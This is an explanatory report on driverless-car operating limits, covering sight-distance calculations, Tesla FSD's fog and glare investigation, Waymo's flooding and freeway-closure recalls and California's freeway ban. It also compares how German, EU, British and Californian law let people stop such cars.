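How far the car can see also depends on the object, since a reflective sign shows up much further away than a pedestrian in a dark coat. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the American regulator NHTSA asked Tesla separately for the distance at which its system detects an object and the distance at which it classifies it. A car that detects a shape at 80 metres but identifies it as a person only at 40 may brake too late. A cautious speed is based on the distance for whichever object likely to be on the road is hardest to see.

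### The sight-distance rule

Let S be the distance that the car can see. Its stopping distance must not be longer:

v·t + v²/(2b) ≤ S

As before, v is the speed, t the delay before braking and b the deceleration. Solving for v gives the highest speed that the rule allows:

v = b·(√(t² + 2S/b) − t)

Suppose the car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, somewhat gentler than firm braking on a dry road. If it can see 50 metres ahead, it may drive at up to about 65 km/h, and at 25 metres, up to about 44 km/h. Halving the distance it can see lowers its maximum speed by only about a third.

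The next table adds two slipperier roads. The braking values are illustrative, since tyres and the depth of the water make a large difference.

| Range of sight | Braking at 4 m/s² | Wet road, 3 m/s² | Ice, 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 95 km/h | 83 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 50 m | 65 km/h | 57 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 25 m | 44 km/h | 39 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 10 m | 26 km/h | 23 km/h | 14 km/h |

A car that stayed at 65 km/h on a wet road with 50 metres of sight would still be doing 33 km/h when it reached the obstacle. Rain also tends to shorten the range of sight. If it cut the 50 metres to 40, the limit on the wet road would drop to 51 km/h.

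Waymo says its system can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road, and that it adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. It also describes tests on closed courses, in a snow chamber and in simulation, and tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow. But it gives no results, such as how far ahead its cars detect a pedestrian in fog, so outsiders cannot check its speeds against the rule.

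The calculation assumes that the obstacle is standing still. If two cars meet on a single-track lane and each can see 50 metres, they have only that distance in which both must stop. Each should therefore be able to stop in 25 metres, which means driving at no more than 44 km/h.

A parked van can hide a pedestrian even when the air is clear and the road is visible for 200 metres. If someone could step out 12 metres ahead, the sight-distance rule has to use 12 metres, which limits the car to 29 km/h. A car that applied this limit at every parked van would crawl through most cities. The rule doesn't specify how likely a hidden pedestrian must be before the car slows down, so designers have to decide.

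Glare is hard to account for because it shortens the view unevenly. A camera facing a low sun may show both pavements clearly for 100 metres and nothing in the bright patch between them. A single value of S for the whole scene would then be badly wrong for the patch, which may be where the car is heading. Glare can also appear within a second as the car turns a corner or leaves a tunnel.

### Turning "no thick fog" into a working limit

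Software can follow a rule to avoid thick fog only if someone has defined thick fog. ISO 34503, from the international standards organisation (ISO, 2023), gives developers a common way to write operating limits. It groups conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rainfall, snowfall, airborne particles and light) and moving elements (including other traffic). The boundaries must be objective, and developers can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in combination with another.

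An invented set of limits in this style might read:

- Included: rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour.
- Included on a condition: between 25 and 50 metres of sight, if the car drives at no more than 40 km/h.
- Excluded: less than 25 metres of sight, or ice on the road.

A limit based on weather, such as rainfall, is easy to publish and to compare with a weather report, but the same rainfall can affect two cars very differently if one is driving in a lorry's spray. A limit based on how far the car can see is closer to the actual danger, because the sight-distance rule uses that distance, but only the car can measure it.

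ISO distinguishes three sets of conditions: those the system is designed for, those it is expected to meet in service, and those around the car at a given moment. Before a launch, a company can compare the first two to predict interruptions. If a city has fog beyond the system's limits on twenty mornings a year, the company can expect suspended service or stopped cars on those mornings. ISO accepts that in practice no written limits will cover everything on the road, and wants cars to have a fallback manoeuvre for when they leave their limits.

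ISO 34503 does not cover requirements for monitoring the conditions, so a company could write limits that meet the standard without showing that its cars can detect when they have crossed one. A related format, OpenODD from the standards body ASAM, is meant to be machine-readable and requires each condition to be measurable and verifiable. This helps with testing in simulation but is of little use to a car that has no sensor for the condition.

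Cars can combine their own measurements, which can include spray behind a lorry that a distant weather station would miss, with outside information about storms they can't yet detect. Waymo describes each of its cars as a mobile weather station that shares data with the rest of the fleet in its city, so one car that enters a fog bank could warn those behind it.

Waymo limits its cars in bad weather in several ways. The mildest is to slow down, which the cars tend to do as fog thickens or rain increases. The company can also keep cars away from certain places. After cars had trouble with flooded roads, it said it would limit access to areas where flash floods could occur, as the Miami Herald (2026) reported.

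A stricter option is to refuse trips. In May 2026 Waymo paused its service in Dallas and Houston before severe weather forecast across Texas, according to Quartz's *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta service* (2026). On Christmas Day 2025, it paused service in San Francisco after an official flash flood warning and resumed later that day, according to *Another Week, Another Pause*, an item on the minor car site Guessing Headlights. Pausing a whole city also halts service on streets that may be safe, but it doesn't depend on each car detecting the danger. Stopping a car already on the road is the last resort.

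### The limits that companies publish

California requires Waymo to file its operating limits with the state. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) allows driving at all hours and in all rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. The table compares these limits with those of three Level 3 motorway systems, in which a driver has to take over on request. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) provides the details of those systems.

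| | Waymo in California | Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | Any posted limit | 50 km/h | 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Roads | All types within the service area | Divided highways in Japan | Mapped, divided highways in Germany, California and Nevada | Mapped, divided highways in Germany |
| At a limit | Car stops in a minimal risk condition | Driver must take over | Driver has 10 seconds to take over | Driver must take over, probably within 10 seconds |
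| If the driver doesn't respond | Does not apply | Car stops, on the outer lane or shoulder if there is one | Car stops in its lane and calls the emergency services | Car stops in its lane |

Waymo's limits are far wider, and also vaguer. Its filing gives no figures for visibility, rainfall or grip, and "widespread" snow is not the kind of objective boundary ISO asks for. Waymo also reserves the right to tighten the limits at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather. The limits its cars follow on a given night may therefore be stricter than the published ones, and the public cannot see them. The filing can also differ from what regulators allow, since it still listed freeways when California barred driverless Waymos from them in November.

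This flexibility has some merit, because a fixed figure could be wrong for a new sensor or a particular hill, and Waymo can respond to a bad night without waiting for an official to approve new wording. But it leaves a regulator with no fixed figure for judging whether a car broke its limits in fog.

The Level 3 systems drive slowly enough to have a margin in poor visibility. With the earlier values for delay and braking, a car must see 43 metres ahead to stop from 60 km/h, and 120 metres from 65 mph (105 km/h), an ordinary freeway speed. But a car at 60 km/h covers 167 metres during a 10-second handover, so a Level 3 system that requests a takeover only when it can no longer see does so too late. Hua and colleagues found no universally accepted time for a safe takeover, and note that complex situations or absorbing activities may require more than 10 seconds.

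### When the fog thickens during a trip

Refusing a trip works only if the bad weather has arrived or been forecast before the car sets out. Fog is often patchy, and a car can drive from clear air into a fog bank in a few seconds.

If a car is doing 65 km/h and the distance it can see suddenly drops from 50 metres to 25, it has to slow to 44 km/h. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, this takes about 2 seconds and 31 metres, including the half-second delay. Until then, the car is going too fast to stop for anything that appears at the edge of its view. Braking at a gentler 1.5 metres per second squared would be easier on the driver behind but would take 68 metres.

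The car has to stop if fog is too thick for driving at any useful speed, but the fog also makes the stopped car harder for other drivers to see. A driver approaching from behind at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 74 metres to stop. If that driver can see only 50 metres ahead, they cannot brake in time to avoid a car stopped in the lane. Creeping on to a lay-by would usually be safer, but the car would then be driving in conditions outside its operating limits.

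The written limit should be well short of what the system can manage, so that the car can still drive well enough to leave the road when it reaches the limit. A car that can drive slowly with 25 metres of visibility, for example, might start looking for a place to stop when visibility falls to 60 metres. Engineers also need a higher threshold for setting off again, say 100 metres, or the car would keep stopping and starting as patches of fog drifted past. With both margins, the company loses rides on days when the fog would have cleared, so it has a commercial reason to keep them small.

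### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

All these measures fail if the car does not detect that its view has worsened. The most detailed public evidence on this comes from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It is a Level 2 system, so a human driver was responsible for the car in every crash described here.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as fog, sun glare or airborne dust. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3s, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is more thorough and can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

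Tesla began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first stage of the agency's investigation. It reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

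Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned that the updated version also fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers properly. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

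In its letter of July 2026, the agency asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Tesla probably did so because drivers found the alerts annoying, though this is only a guess. If visibility is bad for one minute in every 1,000, and the software raises a false alarm in 1% of the good minutes, it gives about ten false alarms for each real one, and drivers soon learn to ignore them. Making the software less sensitive reduces the false alarms but misses more of the real dangers. The agency also asked about this trade-off, including any changes Tesla had made to reduce needless braking.

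The letter also quotes Tesla's public statements that FSD isn't limited to specific conditions and, in a post on X, that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA asked whether such statements are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has. A driver who believed them would have less reason to take over in fog.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about the alerts and the crashes. The investigation was still open when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reviewed it in October, and by early December NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor a closure.

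On 21 November, Tesla began to release version 15 of the software, which handles speed better in bad weather, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). According to the same notes, it also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving modes. That seems unwise while the regulator is still examining whether drivers get enough warning.

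Nine crashes cannot show how often FSD fails in fog, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles its cars drive in such conditions. An attentive driver might also have prevented some of them. The crashes are weak evidence about Waymo, whose cars can also rely on lidar and radar. But they show that a system can keep driving without detecting that its cameras have become unreliable, and in a driverless car no driver would be there to notice.

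The findings matter more for Tesla's own driverless taxis. According to the version 15 notes, FSD and Robotaxi share a vision encoder, the part of the software that turns camera images into data for driving. The taxis may still have stricter weather limits or better checks on their cameras. On 1 July 2025, NHTSA's defects office asked Tesla about its Austin taxi service, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its entire reply confidential, and no public version is available, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

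## What if the car does not notice that it has passed a limit?

A driverless car that fails to detect a limit usually keeps driving, because nothing triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre or a request for help from remote staff. In 2026 a Waymo car drove into a flooded road, and the company reported 24 cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes and construction zones. Waymo responded each time by tightening the limits on where or when its cars could drive. In November it ended driverless freeway rides.

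### Limits known in advance

A service area has a boundary on a map, so engineers can check it before a car sets out, and route-planning software can reject any trip that crosses it. Other limits appear only on the road, and the car may have a few seconds to detect them.

| Limit | How the car can know about it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the service area | Map and the car's position | The map or the position is wrong |
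| Permitted hours | Clock | Very little |
| Planned roadworks | Schedule loaded into the map, then signs and cones | Work starts early or covers more lanes than planned |
| Flooded lane | Forecast for the area, then sensors | The surface hides the depth |
| Police holding back traffic | Sensors | The software may never have met the situation |

San Francisco uses geofences, which are boundaries on a digital map, to keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site summarising an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. The mayor's office reportedly thinks the cars do well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones. A geofence helps because a car kept away from an event doesn't have to interpret a police cordon there.

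### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed down but kept going, and nobody was hurt.

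So the car had noticed the danger but responded wrongly. Waymo told NHTSA that on faster roads its cars might slow for such water without stopping, but did not explain why. One possible reason is that stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous. The car also has to decide early. At 40 mph on a wet road, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 62 metres to stop, and the depth of the water is hard to judge from that distance.

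This would have been a good moment for a confirmation request. A remote assistant might have recognised the flood on camera, and waiting for an answer would have done little harm compared with losing control in deep water. Waymo mentions no such request in its account. The car was empty, so no passenger could press "Pull over" either.

On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its whole fleet from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a permanent fix was still under development on 11 May, when the agency told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

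Waymos still got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco in November, after the new limits took effect. Those limits were aimed at faster roads, so they may not have applied there.

### How a recall can tighten limits

The flooding recall covered 3,791 cars, but none had to go to a garage, because Waymo owns the cars and can change their software and maps itself. "Recall" here means a legal process in which a manufacturer reports a safety defect to NHTSA and explains how it will fix it.

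In its report, Waymo defined the recalled product as its driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". The system was defective with its old limits, and the first remedy was to tighten them. This approach is useful because limits that are too wide can be as dangerous as a faulty part.

A recall also leaves a public record of what went wrong and how many cars it affected, but the record gives less detail about the new limits. Waymo did not publish how much rainfall would keep a car off a road, or which roads were concerned, so outsiders can't check whether the company later loosens the limits. NHTSA requires eight quarterly reports and three annual ones after a recall, but these mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy, not whether it works.

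### Construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area

In the first known freeway entries of 2026, one Waymo drove into a construction zone in Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 April and five more did so on 19 April. The cars passed ramp closure signs. The construction was planned, so the map was the feature best able to prevent these entries. If it had shown the closures, the cars would not have needed to read the signs.

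Waymo began reviewing the Phoenix entries on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. It has not published the extent of these restrictions or when they ended.

On 18 May, seven Waymos drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

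The second cause could arise even with perfect sensors. Suppose traffic ahead brakes sharply, and the next lane is empty because it has been coned off for people working further along it. If the software treats a crash with the car ahead as the greater danger, it may steer between the cones even though it has detected all of them.

A passenger can see cones too, but has little time to act at freeway speed. Even if the passenger promptly asks the car to pull over, it only starts looking for a safe place to stop, and it may not have recognised that it is in a construction zone. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose Waymo sped through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit.

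Remote assistants could not have prevented the first entry unless the car had asked them a question. They might have prevented some of the later ones by blocking that stretch of road for the whole fleet after the first car drove into the closure, as they can now mark an area with a power cut. Waymo has not disclosed how far apart the entries were or whether the cars met the same closure, so it is unclear whether staff had time to do this.

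### The June recall and the return to freeways

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it had found and dealt with the causes. On 8 June, its safety board decided to recall 3,871 cars with the fifth generation of its driving system, all of which could drive on freeways without a driver.

Published dates for the recall and the return to freeways differ, but official documents resolve most of the differences. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) dates Waymo's report to 12 June, and the form the agency posted is dated 17 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the cars' return to freeways in July. In an amended version of its report, dated 2 July, Waymo wrote that it began updating the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

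The two versions also differ in detail. In the first, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo promised only better performance around construction zones and additional operating procedures. In the amended NHTSA report, it described changes to several features:

- The software recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
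- Waymo does more to identify planned construction in advance.
- Remote assistants can do more if a car enters a zone.

The package was sensible because Waymo no longer relied on one feature to catch every error. But most of the measures that operate during a drive still depend on the car first detecting a possible construction zone. Waymo also didn't explain what the remote assistants could now do, or whether they could act before the car requested help.

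### The police traffic break

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

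The patrol cars were carrying out a "traffic break". Hogan, a motoring journalist, explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while people clear debris or a crash further ahead. Hogan hadn't heard of the practice before moving to California, but understood it well enough at first sight to slow down and stay behind.

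A map could not have shown the Waymo where the traffic break was, because a traffic break moves along the road and lasts only as long as the police need it. The car had to infer what the officers wanted. Waymo's June update had improved its response to emergency vehicles, but the company said this applied when the car detected a possible construction zone, so it may not have helped on an ordinary stretch of freeway.

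Hogan doubts that the car would have hit anything, since Waymos are good at avoiding objects. The concern is that people ahead may step onto the road believing the police have cleared it.

### California's restriction and the November recall

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November. The restriction covers both Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson told KQED that the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

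Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in all its markets that same day, a company spokesperson told Kelety. Those markets were the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The order became public only on 17 November, which is probably why some articles date the withdrawal to that week.

On 19 November Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 cars, apparently its entire driverless fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the filing, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The three cars near Burlingame on 5 November were presumably among the first eight incidents, so the three on 9 November were separate.

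Waymo had already tried a narrower limit. The filing quoted by Wilkins says the company changed its operations on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but the next entries came three days later. The Vietnamese newspaper article *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in Tiền Phong, reports that Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

| New limit in 2026 | What prompted it | What followed |
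|---|---|---|
| From 20 April: some freeway driving restrictions | Six entries in Phoenix | Seven entries in the Bay Area on 18 May |
| 19 May: freeway pause until causes fixed | The Bay Area entries | New software, and a return to freeways from 25 June |
| 6 November: less exposure to closed lanes | Entries since 1 October | Three more entries on 9 November |
| 11 November: no driverless freeway rides | The new entries and California's order | Still in force on 30 November |

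The regulators could not have caught any of these errors as they happened. But in June, before the cars returned to freeways, they could have asked for evidence that the new software worked. *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo said at the time it had notified state and federal regulators of the problem. It is not public how closely the regulators examined the fix.

Waymo calls the November recalls "standard steps" in its approach to safety, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Potter reports that the company described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and has cited its record of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That average is little help in judging the danger to a road worker behind a row of cones.

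Waymo also points out that none of the 11 entries caused a collision or injury, but 11 entries are too few to show that the risk is low. If the entries were independent, this record would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a collision risk of up to about one in four per entry. The real risk is probably much lower, since the cars can brake for people and machines they detect.

### An officer hidden by traffic

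Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November over a May collision in which a car recognised an instruction and then lost track of it. Tiền Phong reports that the car stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic at a junction, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction.

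The software had stopped obeying the officer's signal once it could no longer detect the officer. A human driver would normally remember the raised hand and wait. A car should likewise remember other temporary limits. After passing a "road closed" sign, for example, it should treat the road as closed until it has positive evidence that the closure has ended.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed this recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company could correct this behaviour without taking the cars off any roads, but it was still looking for a fix for the closed freeway lane problem.

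### Why remove a whole type of road?

Withdrawing from all freeways is crude, because most stretches of freeway have no roadworks at any given moment. But it removes the need to recognise each closure. If a fleet meets n closures in a month and misses a share q of them, the expected number of entries is

E = n·q

Better software reduces q, while a freeway ban brings n close to zero for freeway closures, so q hardly matters there. For example, a hypothetical fleet that meets 1,000 closures a month and recognises 99.9% of them still drives into one a month. If the fleet grows fivefold, as Waymo reportedly plans to do by the end of 2027, it will meet about five times as many closures. The software would have to cut the share it misses to a fifth to keep the number of entries the same.

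A ban can also fail, for example if the map labels a freeway ramp as an ordinary street. But engineers can look for such errors before the trip, whereas they can't inspect every arrangement of cones in advance. Correcting a map error also protects every car that uses the map.

Narrower limits preserve more of the service. Waymo could keep its cars off freeways with planned closures, or off all freeways at night, when highway crews often work. The first option requires an accurate list of closures, and neither covers an unexpected crash or a traffic break. More entries followed both the April and 6 November restrictions, though Waymo has published too little about them to show exactly which situations they failed to cover.

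The ban also has drawbacks. Engadget notes that it could change routes, make trips longer and affect how Waymo's prices compare with those of Uber and Lyft. It may also add some safety risks, since a trip on city streets exposes the car to more pedestrians, cyclists and junctions. Keeping the cars off freeways reduces the most dangerous version of the problem but doesn't solve it, because they still have to recognise closures at roadworks on city streets, usually at lower speeds. According to GSMinfo, Austin police have reported Waymos entering areas that officers had closed.

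### What would show that the fix works?

The DMV will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that its fixes work. Potter reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways.

A few weeks without an entry would not be enough to show that the rate had fallen sharply. Waymo recorded 11 entries in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or just under two a week. If entries occurred independently at that rate, the chance of two weeks without one would be about 2%, so a gap that long would suggest some improvement. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its old level, Waymo would need about three and a half months of similar driving without an entry.

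Even that is optimistic, because the entries came in groups. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, and three did so on each of two days in November. A long period without entries may only mean that the fleet met few difficult closures. The count in the November filing starts more than three months after the cars returned to freeways, and by then the June remedy could have looked successful.

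A better test would count the closures the cars encounter as well as the ones they enter, and include different arrangements of cones, missing signs, police vehicles and heavy traffic. Waymo can stage the rarer combinations on closed courses and in simulation. In its remaining freeway tests, if the software misses a closure and the specialist behind the wheel intervenes, that would need to count as a software failure, even if the car never crossed the cones.

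Waymo was still working on the remedy on 30 November, according to Rivers, and the DMV has given no timetable for lifting its restriction.

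## What does the law require people to be able to stop?

German and Californian law require that a person away from the car can stop it. European Union rules give passengers a way to request a stop, but let manufacturers choose to have no remote operator. Britain plans to make a licensed operator responsible for dealing with problems during each journey. None of these laws requires anyone to constantly watch a car's driving.

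| | Germany | European Union | Great Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop the car? | The technical supervision | Passengers, by requesting a minimal risk manoeuvre | Left to regulations, but a licensed operator must respond to problems | Every remote assistant and remote driver |
| Must anyone watch it? | No, but a person must respond to its signals | No | No, and a car that needs watching does not count as self-driving | The company must monitor the car's status, not its driving |
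| Who may let it move again? | The technical supervision, if the car also finds the manoeuvre safe | The car after its own checks, an operator, or both | Left to regulations | Largely the company, but the police during a traffic stop |
| What must the company do for emergency services? | No fixed response time in the 2021 law | Mostly a matter for national law | Authorities consult them before permitting a passenger service | Answer within 30 seconds and redirect the fleet within two minutes |

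### Germany's technical supervision

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow cars without a driver in approved areas. Each car needs a human technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*). Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, written before the law was passed, describes a narrow role in which the supervisor may approve or specify a manoeuvre or deactivate the car, while the car plans and carries out all the steering itself.

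The Act gives the technical supervision four main duties:

- assess a manoeuvre when the car proposes one
- deactivate the driving function when the car signals that this is necessary
- act on the car's reports about its own condition
- contact the passengers once the car has entered a minimal risk condition

Each duty of the technical supervision begins with something the car does. The Act also requires the car to be able to drive without permanent monitoring by the technical supervision, so a person can lawfully do this job without watching any car on a screen. A car that misreads a scene with high confidence would not alert this person, just as it would not alert Waymo's remote assistants.

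When the technical supervision orders a stop, the car is meant to enter a minimal risk condition rather than simply lose power. The committee wording in the Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/29875* defines this condition as a standstill in the safest possible place, and allows the car to enter it on its own initiative too. Such a stop is more like a robotaxi's "Pull over" than the red button on a factory machine.

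The law is stricter about restarting the car than about stopping it. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The car stops, proposes the manoeuvre and sends the person overseeing it the data needed to judge it. If the person specifies a different manoeuvre, the car must check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone. The car therefore moves only if the person approves a manoeuvre and the software doesn't reject it as dangerous. This is sensible, but it wouldn't have prevented the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, because the software there had requested help with a question it couldn't resolve itself.

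Switzerland has a similar approval procedure. If the car cannot leave its stopping place by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it, according to Kröger and Brettin.

### EU and UN approval rules

In the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval, where an authority approves the design before the cars go on the road. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the technical rules for driverless cars. As adopted, it requires a way for passengers to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the automated driving system chooses how and where to stop.

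The "remote intervention operator" is optional. Kröger and Brettin explain that if a manufacturer's safety concept includes one, the car must have cameras that let this person assess the cabin and the surroundings. But a car may leave the minimal risk condition after its own checks alone, so a manufacturer could in principle design a car that stops and sets off again without any human looking at it.

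EU rules have also kept fleets small. According to a recital to a 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, the small-series approval scheme, in place since 2022, allows at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. Waymo's American fleet is more than twice that size.

The global rules that the UN's vehicle forum approved in June 2026 come in two forms because countries belong to different agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, which EU countries, Britain and Japan have joined, members that apply a UN regulation recognise each other's approvals. A regulation takes effect only after members have had about six months to object. The United States and China belong instead to the 1998 agreement, which requires a country that votes for a technical regulation to start its own process for adopting it, though the resulting national rules may differ from the regulation.

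The UN rules rely heavily on the manufacturer's own safety argument, so two companies could presumably make different choices about who can stop the car and both get approval. This gives engineers freedom, but passengers and police officers may face a different procedure in every make of car.

### The "stop button" in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is probably the best-known legal provision about a stop button for AI. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state.

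Software that sorts job applications can easily halt in a safe state, because nothing dangerous happens when it stops. A car on a motorway would have to carry out a manoeuvre to meet the same requirement, and it might still stop somewhere unsafe.

Article 14 does not apply directly to driverless cars. Article 2 exempts motor vehicles, and other products covered by certain older approval laws, from most of the Act's requirements. The Act instead changes EU vehicle law so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it writes new technical rules for AI used as a safety component in vehicles.

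"Take into account" is weaker than "apply", so the Commission could decide that a passenger's request and an optional remote operator are enough, and nobody could use Article 14 to insist on a physical button. The Act does list AI safety components in road traffic management as high-risk. Article 14 could therefore apply directly to a system that controls a city's traffic signals, though not to a robotaxi.

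### Britain's licensed operators

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car is driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". A car that needed a person to watch it and be ready to brake would therefore not qualify as self-driving.

When a car has "no user in charge", somebody still has to deal with a breakdown, a crash or a frightened passenger. The Act provides for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. It leaves most details to regulations, including the controls staff must have. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

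The idea of licensing came from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (2022). In *Automated Vehicles*, the two law reform bodies recommended that every such car have a licensed operator. An applicant would need a good reputation, sound finances, professional competence and an establishment in Great Britain, and would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that its operation is safe.

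The German law places its duties on an individual, and a 2026 paper by the research service of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, discusses the technical supervision as a new bearer of liability. Licensing an organisation instead has an advantage, because the company decides how many cars each employee supervises, what they can see and how long their shifts last. An employee given too many cars can do little to avoid responding late.

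France separates the remote operator, who carries out the interventions, from the supervisor, who checks that the procedures are followed, according to the transport ministry's *Remote intervention* (DGITM, 2024). Remote operators need an authorisation and a driving licence for the type of vehicle.

### California: a stop control for every remote assistant

California has the most detailed rules. It adopted a new set on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires every remote assistant to be able to bring a car to a controlled stop "in its current travel path" and keep it there without any automated driving. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends this requirement to commercial services.

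Earlier in the year, only Motional had told Senator Markey that its remote staff may direct a car to stop. The other companies may already have had such a control without mentioning it, or may have needed to add one for California.

Stopping in the current path will often mean stopping in a traffic lane, even on a freeway. Remote assistants may also alert the car that it needs to enter a minimal risk condition, which lets the car look for a better place to stop. The rules do not specify when staff should choose one kind of stop over the other, or how soon the car must respond.

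The law can also require a stop control without requiring companies to look for reasons to use it. A state law in force since 1 July 2026, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), requires companies to "continuously monitor the status" of each car. Under the DMV's rules, this means monitoring the car's status, functions and communication link over a network with a backup. A system that checks every few seconds whether each car is connected and working could probably meet this requirement without detecting that one had driven past a school bus.

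California also requires companies to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside their operating limits, and to describe how a car identifies weather that should make it stop. These requirements cover the car's design and documentation, and they cannot guarantee that it recognises every limit on the road.

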